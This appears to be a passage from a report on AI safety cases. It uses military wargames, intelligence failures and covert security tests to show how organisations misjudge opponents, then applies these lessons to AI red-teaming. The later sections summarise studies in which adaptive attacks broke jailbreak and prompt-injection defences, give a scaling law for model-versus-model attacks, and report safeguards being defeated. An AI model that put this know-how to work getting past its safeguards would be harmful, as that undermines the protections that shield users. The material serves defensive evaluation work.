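Mirror-imaging is an easy mistake to make when writing a safety case. In the earlier misuse example, the experts who write the harmful requests may be describing how they would do it themselves. DeepMind's premise about Gemini applied a conclusion about humans under ordinary oversight to an AI model, which may fail in different ways. One check is to ask whether the evidence for each statement about what the opponent will do comes from opponents or from the people writing the safety case.

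### How the staff took control of Red

Some limits on Red applied from the start. Red had to provide detailed documentation for every capability it wanted, and the standard for acceptance seemed high to Van Riper. Blue had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, including an airborne laser. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50, due in 2008, had arrived a year early. Van Riper judged that nobody should draw conclusions from the apparent success of Blue's missile defence.

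Red could not start significant offensive action between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The control staff, who ran the exercise and ruled on results, said they had too few people for 24-hour operations. They then changed the rules for these hours twice in two days. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but Van Riper quotes a message of 29 July under which, on land, Red "will not initiate combat but Blue may".

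After Red's strike, the control staff had to decide which ships Blue had lost. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had assessed the simulated hits ship by ship. But the staff worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue, and ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The report's table shows many ships that the officer judged out of action but the staff ruled fully operational.

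Red lost its independence on 29 July, when the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The director did this because Blue had not yet weakened Red enough for the landings that live troops were about to carry out. Messages from that day specify which Red air-defence units should expose themselves to Blue's strikes, and set out a plan to switch off the rest if the strikes failed. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

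Van Riper had also said on 29 July that Red would use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused because this did not fit the enemy general's persona. Van Riper replied in his report that the persona he had been given clearly included a willingness to use them. Red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August and was told that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Kernan later said that contaminating the landing area would have meant waiting, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. All three reasons may be true, but the second and third have nothing to do with what a real enemy would do.

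By 5 August, Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands. The control staff told Red to script a surrender on two of them, so that Blue had to attack only the other two. Blue had also failed to find the enemy general, although Red had put his position into the simulation on 1 August. From 5 August, the staff scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

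### Rating the constraints one by one

Van Riper's report is useful both for its list of grievances and for its ratings of how much each constraint weakened the conclusions anyone could draw from the exercise. He first reviewed six statements of the exercise's purpose. Their verbs varied (demonstrate, explore, validate), and he settled on "assess" because it appeared in three of the six. He then described each constraint, gave any reason the staff had offered, and added in brackets his judgement of the constraint's effect on the assessment.

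| Constraint on Red | Reason the staff gave | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue's forces as they deployed before the exercise | Blue could not adjust its first orders in time | moderate |
| No significant offensives at night | too few staff | significant |
| Changes to the night rules | none recorded | minimal |
| No independent reporters to question Blue's actions | none recorded | minor |
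| Exercise director gives Red its orders | Blue was not ready for the landings | very significant |
| No chemical weapons | out of character; too secret | significant |
| Surrender on two islands | Blue lacked the forces to take all four | moderate alone |

This is more precise than calling the whole exercise "rigged", as press reports did. Van Riper's low ratings also make his high ones more believable, since someone who only wanted to discredit the exercise would have had little reason to rate any constraint on his own force as minor.

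The surrender shows another strength of the method. Van Riper rates the surrender's own effect as moderate but the cumulative effect of the scripting as very significant. He also lists three possible reasons the staff needed a surrender: Red was too strong by design, the net assessment had failed to focus Blue's attacks, or the simulation had left Red with too many forces. Only the second would count against the concept being tested.

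The audit also found that one piece of evidence had been credited to the wrong source. In a review on 1 August, Blue's commander presented a planned special-operations raid as a sign that the net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the plan came directly from the control staff, who later "reverse-engineered" a link to the database. At the September briefing, Cash praised the net assessment for persuading the commander to target a few individuals instead of attacking with a large force. If he meant the same raid, the command was still citing it six weeks after the review.

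The method has weaknesses too. Van Riper calls his ratings subjective, and he never defines "moderate" or "significant". He was also rating restrictions on himself. He already distrusted the concepts, and Zenko writes that he set out to win outright to expose their shortcomings. Some of his claims don't depend on his judgement, because he quotes the staff's messages with dates and times. His view of what the enemy general would "really" have done is harder to check.

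### The case for the command

Kernan thought that Van Riper had confused an experiment with an exercise. He thought its main purpose was to test whether new headquarters, planning methods and communications worked, rather than to see who won. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and the military needed many of those forces for real operations after the September 2001 attacks. If the simulated fleet had stayed sunk, the real paratroopers and marines would have had nothing to do. Kernan told Zenko that he "didn't have a lot of choice". Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also defended the exercise and said that "the money was well spent".

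This is a good argument for refloating the ships. Some of what the command wanted to learn did not require an enemy that could act freely. For example, one new system let the commander stay in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft, and the command could test that about as well against a scripted opponent. The argument is much weaker for tests of the main hypothesis, which was about beating a determined enemy.

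The simulation had also favoured Red in ways that Van Riper's report mostly leaves out. Commercial shipping confined the live ships to narrow lanes near the coast. Kernan explained that the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match, which put it right off Red's shore instead of over the horizon, where the navy would normally fight. The staff had switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they had kept firing at civilian traffic.

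Van Riper does report a different fault, which prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the naval expert removed every hit by air-launched missiles, the total fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. That fault evidently mattered little, but the recount does not show what would have happened to a fleet farther out with its defences on. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical blog post, argues that a reset was the only sensible response to such a "victory". But its author admits to finding at least three versions of events and being unable to tell which is true, and notes that the official report does not attribute the fleet's loss to these faults.

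The exercise is weak evidence that a real enemy could sink a US carrier group in ten minutes. The staff's figure of four ships is no better as an estimate, since it came from what the schedule required. The finding that Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming is more reliable, because they missed the preparations before any faulty missile model affected the result. Cash accepted that the modelling had "anomalies" but still asked why the staff had not anticipated the attack.

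### What the command's own report conceded

In September, Kernan denied that the command had decided the outcome in advance, saying, "We did not preconceive anything." The command's 752-page final report, which became public years later, seems to contradict him. Zenko quotes a passage from it stating that the staff gradually restricted Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". The command also conceded that the changing rules may have given Blue an advantage.

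Accounts differ on how much this matters. The summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". That could be true without meaning much, given the previous year's 21 missiles. According to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the command rated the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Jones, a *Washington Post* writer, had requested the release of Van Riper's report.

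Kernan did, however, say that only two of the command's four main concepts were ready to go forward. The net assessment and "effects-based operations", the plan to combine every kind of national power, needed more work. Van Riper accepted that the exercise might have helped to develop some procedures and techniques.

The remaining disagreement is about the hypothesis. Myers wrote that US forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale desired, but would be able to within the decade if the Pentagon followed the command's recommendations. Supporting that forecast requires evidence from operations against an enemy trying to prevent them, and the exercise could not provide any after 29 July. There may have been contrary evidence before the exercise. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that three of the concepts had done so badly in smaller tests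 that independent analysts recommended scrapping them, and that the command then replaced those analysts with its own. Both men worked on red teams for the exercise, so they are not neutral either.

### The same audit for an AI red team

A developer could keep Van Riper's format for an AI red-team exercise and fix its main weakness, the undefined ratings. In the worked example on misuse, the red team found that safeguards delayed attackers by 20 weeks, and the model stayed within its risk limit as long as the true delay was at least about 13.5 weeks, which leaves a margin of 6.5 weeks. The developer can call a constraint "significant" if it could account for more than 6.5 weeks by itself, and "minor" otherwise. The entries below are invented.

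| Constraint on the red team | Side it favours | Possible effect on the 20 weeks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers must work alone | developer | could be 10 weeks too high | significant |
| Testers stop work while staff review each success | developer | could be 1 week too high | minor |
| Testers receive a full description of the safeguards | red team | probably too low | conservative |
| Managers disallow a success as unrealistic | developer | unknown | report the result with and without it |

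Van Riper's audit lacked the second column. If he had included it, the position of the virtual fleet would have appeared beside the night rules, and readers could have seen that the errors went in both directions.

Constraints that are insignificant individually can still add up. Seven that each account for one week would reduce the 20 weeks to 13. By the earlier formula, the uplift would then be about 0.032 successes a year, just over the limit of 0.03.

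One person from the red team and one from the side that built the safeguards should rate the constraints separately, and the developer should publish both sets of ratings. The two would probably agree about most constraints, as Van Riper and the command might have about the night rules. A disagreement, such as one over the enemy general's persona, reveals an assumption about the opponent that needs its own evidence.

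Each constraint also needs a date, since it affects only later results. If managers start choosing the testers' targets in the second week, the first week's results still count as free play. The developer should keep the testers' original results alongside any later ruling. Developers often have good reason to repair a weakness and let testing continue, just as Kernan had good reason to refloat his ships. Later results then apply to the repaired system, but the testers' original success is still evidence of how well the developer had judged its attackers before the test.

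## Other exercises, covert tests and estimates that misjudged an opponent

Writers on wargaming often compare Millennium Challenge with the games Japan's navy played before the Battle of Midway, in which the staff also overturned awkward results, though the usual account of the Midway games is oversimplified.

### The rulings before Midway

In early May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku gathered his commanders aboard the battleship *Yamato* to war-game a plan to seize Midway and destroy the US fleet when it came to defend the island. The plan assumed that the American carriers would arrive only after the attack on Midway had begun. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, presided over the game.

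In the usual telling of Japan's wargame for the Midway operation, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers and the umpire's dice gave nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*, and even *Kaga* reappeared in a later game. A month later, in the actual battle, US aircraft sank both ships and two more carriers. *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) notes that people usually cite this game as the best example of how not to run a wargame.

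The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives two reasons for doubt. No records of the game survive, and the story about the dice depends on Fuchida Mitsuo, a pilot whose memoirs contain several known errors, including a false claim that he attended Japan's surrender. Ugaki's ruling was also reasonable. The bombers in the game flew from land, and in the real battle dive-bombers did the damage, while B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude without hitting any ships.

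The story also changes as people retell it. Caffrey writes that Ugaki restored both carriers and commanded the carrier force, but its commander was Vice Admiral Nagumo. Hanson (2016) writes in *Improving Operational Wargaming* that *Akagi* returned to play instead of *Kaga*.

Another ruling is more damaging. According to Hanson, the officer playing the Americans brought his carriers in early and attacked Nagumo's flank. An umpire declared the move "impossible" and removed the carriers, although the player pleaded with him in tears. Hanson cites another Japanese officer, Chihaya Masataka, so the account does not depend on Fuchida alone. The real US carriers attacked from much the same place and time.

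Cutting nine hits to three corrected an estimate of bomber accuracy, but calling a move "impossible" ruled out something the opponent was free to do. Someone asked during the games how Nagumo would respond to carriers on his flank. The answer was vague and nobody prepared for that situation, according to the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

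Within days, the Battle of the Coral Sea provided more evidence. On 7 and 8 May, US aircraft sank one Japanese carrier and badly damaged another, and a third lost too many planes to sail for Midway. The planners met again on 25 May, heard a report on the battle and left the plan unchanged. A better game would at least have given Nagumo a plan for responding to an ambush, though it might not have saved the Japanese fleet, since US codebreakers had read enough of its radio traffic to set one.

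### Israel's "Concept" of 1973

Before the war of October 1973, Israel assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. This assumption was unusually explicit, and the Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, called it "the conception".

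This was based on good intelligence. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, much of it came from a spy in the Egyptian leadership, later identified as Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the previous president. Marwan reported that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range bombers and Scud missiles before going to war.

Sadat then changed his mind. After April 1973, Marwan told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Sadat now thought anti-aircraft missiles would protect his army well enough for it to cross the Suez Canal and advance about five miles. Marwan had been the source of the Concept, and he had now in effect withdrawn it. The Soviet Union also delivered Scuds in August, although according to a record in the Israel State Archives, the source said just before the war that Egypt's new missiles were not yet operational.

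Israel correctly judged that Egypt could not win control of the air, but wrongly assumed that Egypt needed to before attacking. In an inability argument's terms, it measured its opponent's capability fairly well but set the level needed for an attack too high, because it assumed a more ambitious attack than the one Sadat planned. *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War* (Alpher, 2023), a former Israeli intelligence officer's account, adds that Israel underestimated Egypt's anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles, the weapons that a short advance required. An AI developer could make the same mistake by proving that a model lacks an ability that the harm doesn't require.

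By early October there was plenty of evidence that the Concept had failed. Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 during a war scare in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan had flown secretly to Israel to warn Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria was ready and that Egypt would probably join in. Israeli intelligence explained each item away, saying that Egypt was holding an exercise, Syria feared an Israeli strike, and the king was guessing. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The official estimate was still "low probability", and the ministers and generals who relied on the analysts' division did not know that these analysts disagreed.

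The scare in May had made matters worse. Marwan had warned of war, military intelligence had disagreed, and no war came. On 3 October the head of research reminded Meir of this success, but it was weak evidence, because an analyst who always predicted peace would also have been right in May. Brookings also notes that much of Egypt's artillery and bridging equipment had stayed near the canal after the scare ended.

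The first assumption was made far more dangerous by a second, that Israel would have enough warning to call up its reservists, who made up about 80% of the army. The Director of Military Intelligence had guaranteed that warning, but the commission found "no grounds" for such an absolute promise. Because commanders trusted the guarantee, they had no detailed plan for the regular army to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

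Israel relied on two assumptions, that Egypt would not attack and that there would be time to mobilise if it did. The same analysts were responsible for both, and they interpreted every warning sign in the light of the Concept, so if the Concept was wrong, the warning was likely to fail as well. Anthropic's argument that its staff would notice a misbehaving model in time has a similar weakness if the staff look less carefully because they already believe the model is safe.

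The warning came at about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October and gave 18:00 as the time of the attack, which began at 14:00. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel recovered and won, but 2,656 of its people died. The commission recommended removing the Director of Military Intelligence, his head of research and the army's chief of staff. Israel also set up rival analysis units and a group to challenge accepted views. Alpher considers these reforms useful overall, yet the Palestinian uprising of 1987 was still a complete surprise. Brookings describes another failure in 1982, when military intelligence was reluctant to challenge the Mossad's trust in its Lebanese allies.

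### Covert tests and what managers did with them

The staff of a wargame decide whether an attack worked, but the result of a covert test depends on whether the testers get past the guards, so managers who dislike that result have to dispute the test or ignore it.

The US Navy formed Red Cell in the 1980s under Richard Marcinko, the first commander of SEAL Team Six, to test whether its bases could stop terrorists. We Are The Mighty, a military news and entertainment site, reports that the team took hostages and sometimes whole bases, even though it had warned the bases it was coming. The warnings should have helped the defenders, so the breaches are stronger evidence of weak security, but such accounts don't include the number of attempts that failed.

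Marcinko told SOFREP, a site run by special-operations veterans, that embarrassed commands became defensive instead of fixing the weaknesses and supported reducing Red Cell to staff posts. Marcinko was not neutral, and the commands may have had a legitimate complaint. A participant in a 1986 exercise at Seal Beach, California, sued the Navy, alleging that a team had captured him at his home and beaten him. He received about $65,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Creeping Up*, and the Navy admitted no wrongdoing. When testers go too far, managers have a good reason to restrict them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the motive is safety or embarrassment.

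The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a Red Team that tried to get past security at major airports. Bogdan Dzakovic, who had served on the team for seven years, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had succeeded "up to 90% of the time" (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). That figure is a maximum, so the average was presumably lower. He also said that managers had sometimes ordered the team not to write up its findings. The tests continued until a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bag Scanning System Called Easily Foiled*.

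The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) investigated the allegation of a deliberate cover-up and did not substantiate it. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, nevertheless concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the Red Team and put the public at risk. Heeding the team still might not have prevented the attacks, because airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, assuming that hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. A test that ended at the checkpoint could not have shown that this assumption was wrong.

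In 2015 ABC News reported that airport screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed 67 of 70 covert tests by their department's inspector general. If those tests were typical, 70 are enough to conclude that the true failure rate was almost certainly above 85%.

This time the government responded by reassigning the agency's acting head, and the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the long airport queues of early 2016 to the reforms and retraining that followed. Two years later, ABC reported another round of tests with a failure rate of around 80%, so the reforms had helped only modestly, if at all. Screeners had done better in the TSA's own covert tests than in an outside contractor's, which suggests that airport staff were testing their colleagues too gently.

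### What the scoring rules assume

Most exercises cannot use real weapons, so their results depend on assumptions about what each weapon would do. In May 2025 more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries took part in Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy and using drones, had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 strikes on other targets in about half a day. An Estonian who led part of the opposing force said it had eliminated two battalions in a day.

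The NATO troops had apparently assumed that they could move and camp much as they always had. One participant recalled them leaving tents and vehicles unconcealed, which is direct evidence of carelessness regardless of what the drones would have hit. The count of 17 vehicles is less certain, because it depends on rulings about simulated strikes, as the nine hits at Midway did, and the most striking descriptions came from the winning side. The testers were also Ukrainians standing in for Russians, and they may have been better with drones than the enemy NATO expects to face, or just different. No war has followed, so nobody can compare the result with a real attack.

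People who write scoring rules may have a stake in the result. Before the US entered the Second World War, its army held large manoeuvres to try out new weapons, including the tank destroyer, a lightly armoured vehicle with a powerful gun. The head of the tank-destroyer programme supplied the guide that umpires used to judge the vehicle's performance. The guide overstated the vehicle's power, Caffrey writes, and in early battles commanders used it too aggressively, "with tragic results". A similar conflict of interest would arise in AI if a safeguards team wrote the rubric for deciding whether a jailbreak counts.

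An accurate forecast of an opponent's losses can still mislead if it ignores how the opponent replaces them. A German wargame of the invasion of the Soviet Union predicted that by early November the attackers would have destroyed 240 Soviet divisions, leaving 60. In the real campaign, they had destroyed 248 by then but still faced 220, because the Soviets had raised new divisions, which the game had not allowed for. A company that measures its success against misuse by the number of accounts it bans can make the same error if banned users open new ones.

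### Opponents judged too strong

Some misjudgements run the other way. In 1976 the CIA let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, examine its intelligence on Soviet strategic forces and write rival estimates. One reason to try this was that the agency had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1960s.

The best-known panel, under the historian Richard Pipes, assumed that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and interpreted the evidence on that basis. It forecast that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they actually had about 235. It also found no sign of a new system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed one already. This reasoning made the claim impossible to refute, because it treated a failure to find the system as evidence that the system existed. Opponents of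 arms control used the panel's conclusions to argue for higher military spending. In its estimates from 1974 to 1986, the CIA also consistently overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces, according to an internal review in 1989.

In February 2022, news outlets reported that General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. US intelligence had correctly predicted that Russia would invade. But Ukraine held the city, and Russian forces withdrew from the area about five weeks after the war began.

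The forecast overestimated Russia's army and underestimated Ukraine's. That March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. CNN reported that the State Department's small intelligence bureau had judged Ukrainian resistance more accurately but had not changed the general view. As in Israel in 1973, people inside the intelligence system had a better estimate than the one that reached senior leaders.

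Whether it is safer to overestimate an opponent depends on the decision being made. Assuming that Kyiv would fall quickly was cautious when deciding whether to evacuate an embassy, but it made sending weapons look futile. Senator Angus King argued afterwards that a better forecast would have led the US to help Ukraine sooner. Similarly, an AI developer that assumes very capable attackers will be careful about releasing a model, but it may also conclude that ordinary safeguards aren't worth building. A safety case that describes an assumption as conservative should therefore specify the decision for which it is conservative.

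### Why red teams fail inside organisations

In several of these cases, someone had the right answer and the organisation did not use it. The Defense Science Board examined why this happens and found the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

Red teams can fail, according to the board, when their members do not take the job seriously, often because nobody has given them a clear objective. A team playing the enemy may also be too weak to be a challenge, or may fall into mirror-imaging, as Blue's staff did in Millennium Challenge. A team that is too close to the people it is testing starts trying to work out what its sponsor wants to hear, while one that is too far away becomes "just another sideline critic". The board thought the organisation's culture might matter most, and observed that the organisations most in need of a red team often have a culture hostile to it.

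The board's own example is a US missile-defence programme. For more than ten years, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers without special expertise or secret information designed, and often built, ways to defeat the defences. Several worked in flight tests. This was excellent evidence against any assumption that only an advanced state could defeat the defences, but the board could not tell whether it had much effect on the programme.

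The board also warns that a red team loses decision-makers' trust if it leaks its findings. But the FAA kept the results of its airport tests secret and did little with them, while the TSA began its reforms after a leak. Dzakovic argued that secrecy had kept the weaknesses in place. The board's preferred model allows findings to stay secret and still lead to changes. It is a Navy programme that has searched since the early 1970s for ways an enemy could find US missile submarines. The programme has stable funding and access to the details, and it answers to a senior official outside the submarine programme who can order changes. An AI red team that reports only to the managers responsible for launching the model has no such outside official.

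This study also had a sponsor. One of its examples of a successful red team is a 1998 commission on missile threats chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, who was Secretary of Defense when the board delivered its advice. The example may well be sound, but his position could have influenced the choice.

### Cases chosen because they failed

These cases are famous because something went wrong, or seemed to, so they are a poor guide to how often ignoring a red team leads to disaster. Suppose that planners draw up 1,000 plans and dismiss a warning about 900 of them. Eighteen of those 900 plans end in disaster, as do two of the other 100. The rate of disaster is 2% in both groups, so in this example dismissing the warnings made no difference. But a historian who studies only the 20 disasters will find a dismissed warning in 90% of them and may conclude that dismissing warnings leads to disaster.

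Hindsight also affects how people classify a case. Japan's navy held wargames before its attack on Pearl Harbor too. In the September 1941 game, the officers playing the Americans disrupted the attack and sank two Japanese carriers, so the planners changed the route. Hanson treats this as a model of how to use a wargame. The Defense Science Board lists Pearl Harbor among unsuccessful red teams, because the planners never questioned the choice of targets or whether an attack would make America willing to compromise. The games tested whether the attack would work but not whether it was wise, so both judgements are defensible.

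The organisation that ignored its evidence in May 1942 had acted on evidence from the Pearl Harbor games eight months earlier. The US Naval War College also used games successfully, although it had very poor intelligence on Japan's weapons between the world wars. According to Caffrey, its teachers gave the Japanese side different strengths in each year's main game, and students had to discover them during play. After the war began, Admiral Chester Nimitz sent two officers to search the old records. They found two games whose settings were close to current intelligence and brought back the plans from those years. A developer that doesn't know how capable its attackers are could likewise test against several versions of them.

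For AI, these failures are best read as evidence that organisations can make certain mistakes even with capable people and a great deal at stake. They justify precautions that take little effort, but they cannot show how likely an AI company is to make the same mistakes. Wars are rare, so a general may wait decades to learn whether an assumption was right, whereas an AI developer can repeat many of its tests every week. But the developer cannot get such regular feedback on the catastrophes that safety cases are meant to rule out.

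AI companies could collect the data that military history lacks. If they logged every assumption about an attacker and every red-team result that managers overruled, including the many that never caused trouble, they could eventually calculate how often the managers were right.

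## Red teams as stand-ins for real attackers

A log of overruled results would show how often managers were right to doubt a red team, but not whether the team was as good as the real attackers it stood in for. In the earlier five-line safety case, ten specialists failed to get harmful help from a model, and the company's conclusion followed only if no real attacker was more capable than those specialists.

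Clymer and colleagues state this premise explicitly. The developer in their paper claims that its testers are, on average, more skilled than novice attackers, and that they have competitive resources and good reason to try hard. The uplift estimate described earlier depends on this claim.

### Evidence that a red team is good enough

A developer can't measure attackers it has never encountered, so most of its evidence is about how it set up the red team. The first two columns of the table below follow Clymer and colleagues' recommendations.

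| Evidence | Why it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: contractors have a record of defeating AI safeguards | they should be more skilled than novices | how they compare with more capable attackers |
| Pay: a wage plus a bonus for success | testers have a reason to keep trying | some attackers want to succeed more than any bonus could make a tester want to |
| No shares in the company | testers gain nothing from a launch | contractors may still want the next contract |
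| Time: months of testing, with weak performers replaced | testers can try slow approaches and are less likely to coast | all the attackers together have far more hours |
| Access: at least the tools and information attackers have | testers start with no handicap | tools that appear after the test |
| No training on the team's attempts | safeguards don't adapt to these particular testers | whether they resist people who think differently |

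If a developer trains its safeguards on everything the testers try, and the same testers then fail, the safeguards may work only against those testers. Clymer and colleagues make one exception for routine patching of weaknesses, because the developer would also do that after release.

Real attackers can also break the law in ways that testers can't, such as bribing an employee or using a stolen identity. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, experts adjust for illegal methods when they estimate how long it takes to get around an account ban. No test supports that adjustment, so the developer should report the estimate with and without it.

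Comparing testers and attackers by their average skill leaves another gap, because there are many more attackers than testers. Suppose skill follows a bell curve and the average tester is two standard deviations above the average novice. That tester would be better than about 98% of novices, but in a group of 10,000, about 230 novices would be better still. If testers vary as much as novices do, the best of the 10,000 would typically be slightly better than the best of ten testers. This matters mainly for jailbreaks, because one person can discover a jailbreak that everyone else can use. Clymer and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a public competition that pays only for successes, which lets the developer draw on a much larger group.

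### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, show how misleading a weak stand-in for a real attacker can be. They retested 12 defences, mostly from published research. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which text that a model reads for a user, such as an email, makes the model act against the user.

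Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but they used fixed lists of old attacks or automated searches that nobody had adapted to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues let their attackers respond to each defence and gave them much more computing power. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71% of attacks.

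The defences had not changed, so the low attack success rates in the original evaluations mostly reflected the attackers' limits. Similarly, GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted every attack on a fixed list with no added defence, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Yet for every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. A developer that had hired only one of these three people would have missed weaknesses that other participants found.

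The comparison somewhat favors the human participants, because many people worked on each scenario while the search had only one run per scenario. But the competition rewarded short attacks, and real attackers have no particular reason to care about length, so participants probably spent some of their effort shortening attacks that already worked.

The competition also shows why the average success rate per attempt is a bad measure. In one challenge, 9% of attempts worked against an undefended model and 24% worked against the same model behind a filter. It is more likely that different people made the attempts, or that they had learned something in between, than that the filter helped them. Nasr and colleagues warn that many submissions in open competitions come from inexperienced people, who lower the average.

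These results are strong evidence against relying on a low attack success rate when the attackers could not adapt. They don't show that every AI company's safeguards are equally weak, since the researchers tested most of the defences separately and companies usually combine several. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers the details of every defence, which applies Kerckhoffs's principle to red teams.

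### Testers who fall behind the model

Attackers and testers can both use AI models, so their ability depends partly on which models they have. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the choice of model matters. They had 22 models attack 29 others, in over 600 pairings, using versions of the attackers that would not refuse to take part. For each pairing, they recorded the share of harmful requests that the attacker got the target to fulfil.

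They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

*δ* = ln[ *a* / (1 − *a*) ] − ln[ *t* / (1 − *t*) ]

and the success rate *S* roughly follows

ln[ *S* / (1 − *S*) ] = *kδ* + *b*

This gives an S-shaped curve. The median fit across most of the targets has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. Against a target that scores 80%, an attacker would succeed about 15% of the time if it scored 70%, 31% if it scored 80%, and 65% if it scored 90%.

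Suppose the same people test each new model a company makes and need longer every time. The curve predicts this trend even if the company puts no extra work into safeguards, because the models have become more capable and the testers have not. The trend therefore doesn't by itself show that the company's safeguards are improving. The company is then safer from attackers whose capability also stays the same, but attackers can switch to newer models.

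Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will become less effective red-teamers once models surpass them in general ability. The forecast uses an exam score of 89.8% to stand for a person's ability and assumes that current automated attacks are representative of what people do. They acknowledge that people carry discoveries from one problem to the next, which the automated attackers in their study did not do. In Nasr and colleagues' later competition, people still found weaknesses that automated search missed. The forecast therefore seems more useful as a warning about ordinary testers than about experts with good tools.

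The curve also can't replace a test of a particular model. Four early versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, resisted attack much better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of how Meta trained them. A specialised attacker could also be better at attacking than its exam score suggests.

The curve does show that a red-team result goes out of date when attackers get better models. The AI Security Institute found that recent models anyone can download performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out. A developer could write that event into the "expiry" field of its assumption, next to the date.

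New attack tools can have the same effect more suddenly. Anthropic's classifiers had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, with only one fully successful attack. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that an automated attack had defeated them too, which it believed was a first. The human red-teaming was good evidence of what people could do with the tools they had, but not of what this attack could do.

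### Hours and dollars

A pass-or-fail result would conceal most of these changes, because nearly every system fails. AISI's red team has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the time it needs varies enormously:

- Two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed, according to the AI Security Institute in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- Across several generations of models, the time to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours, Computer Weekly reported.
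- For a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for some other kinds of harm, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the team's leader. Between companies, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours.
- In May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

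A pass/fail test counts a safeguard as failed however long the red team took to break it, although an attacker who gives up after an hour would succeed in some of these cases and not in others. If the report gives the time taken instead of only a "fail", readers can compare it with an assumption about how long attackers will persist and use it in an uplift model.

The figures are for experts. A novice would presumably take longer to find the same weakness, but nobody can work out how much longer without testing novices as well. The ten-minute figure also shows that a safety case has to use the time measured for the kind of harm it covers. A company that has put most of its effort into biology can't use its biology result to support a claim about hacking.

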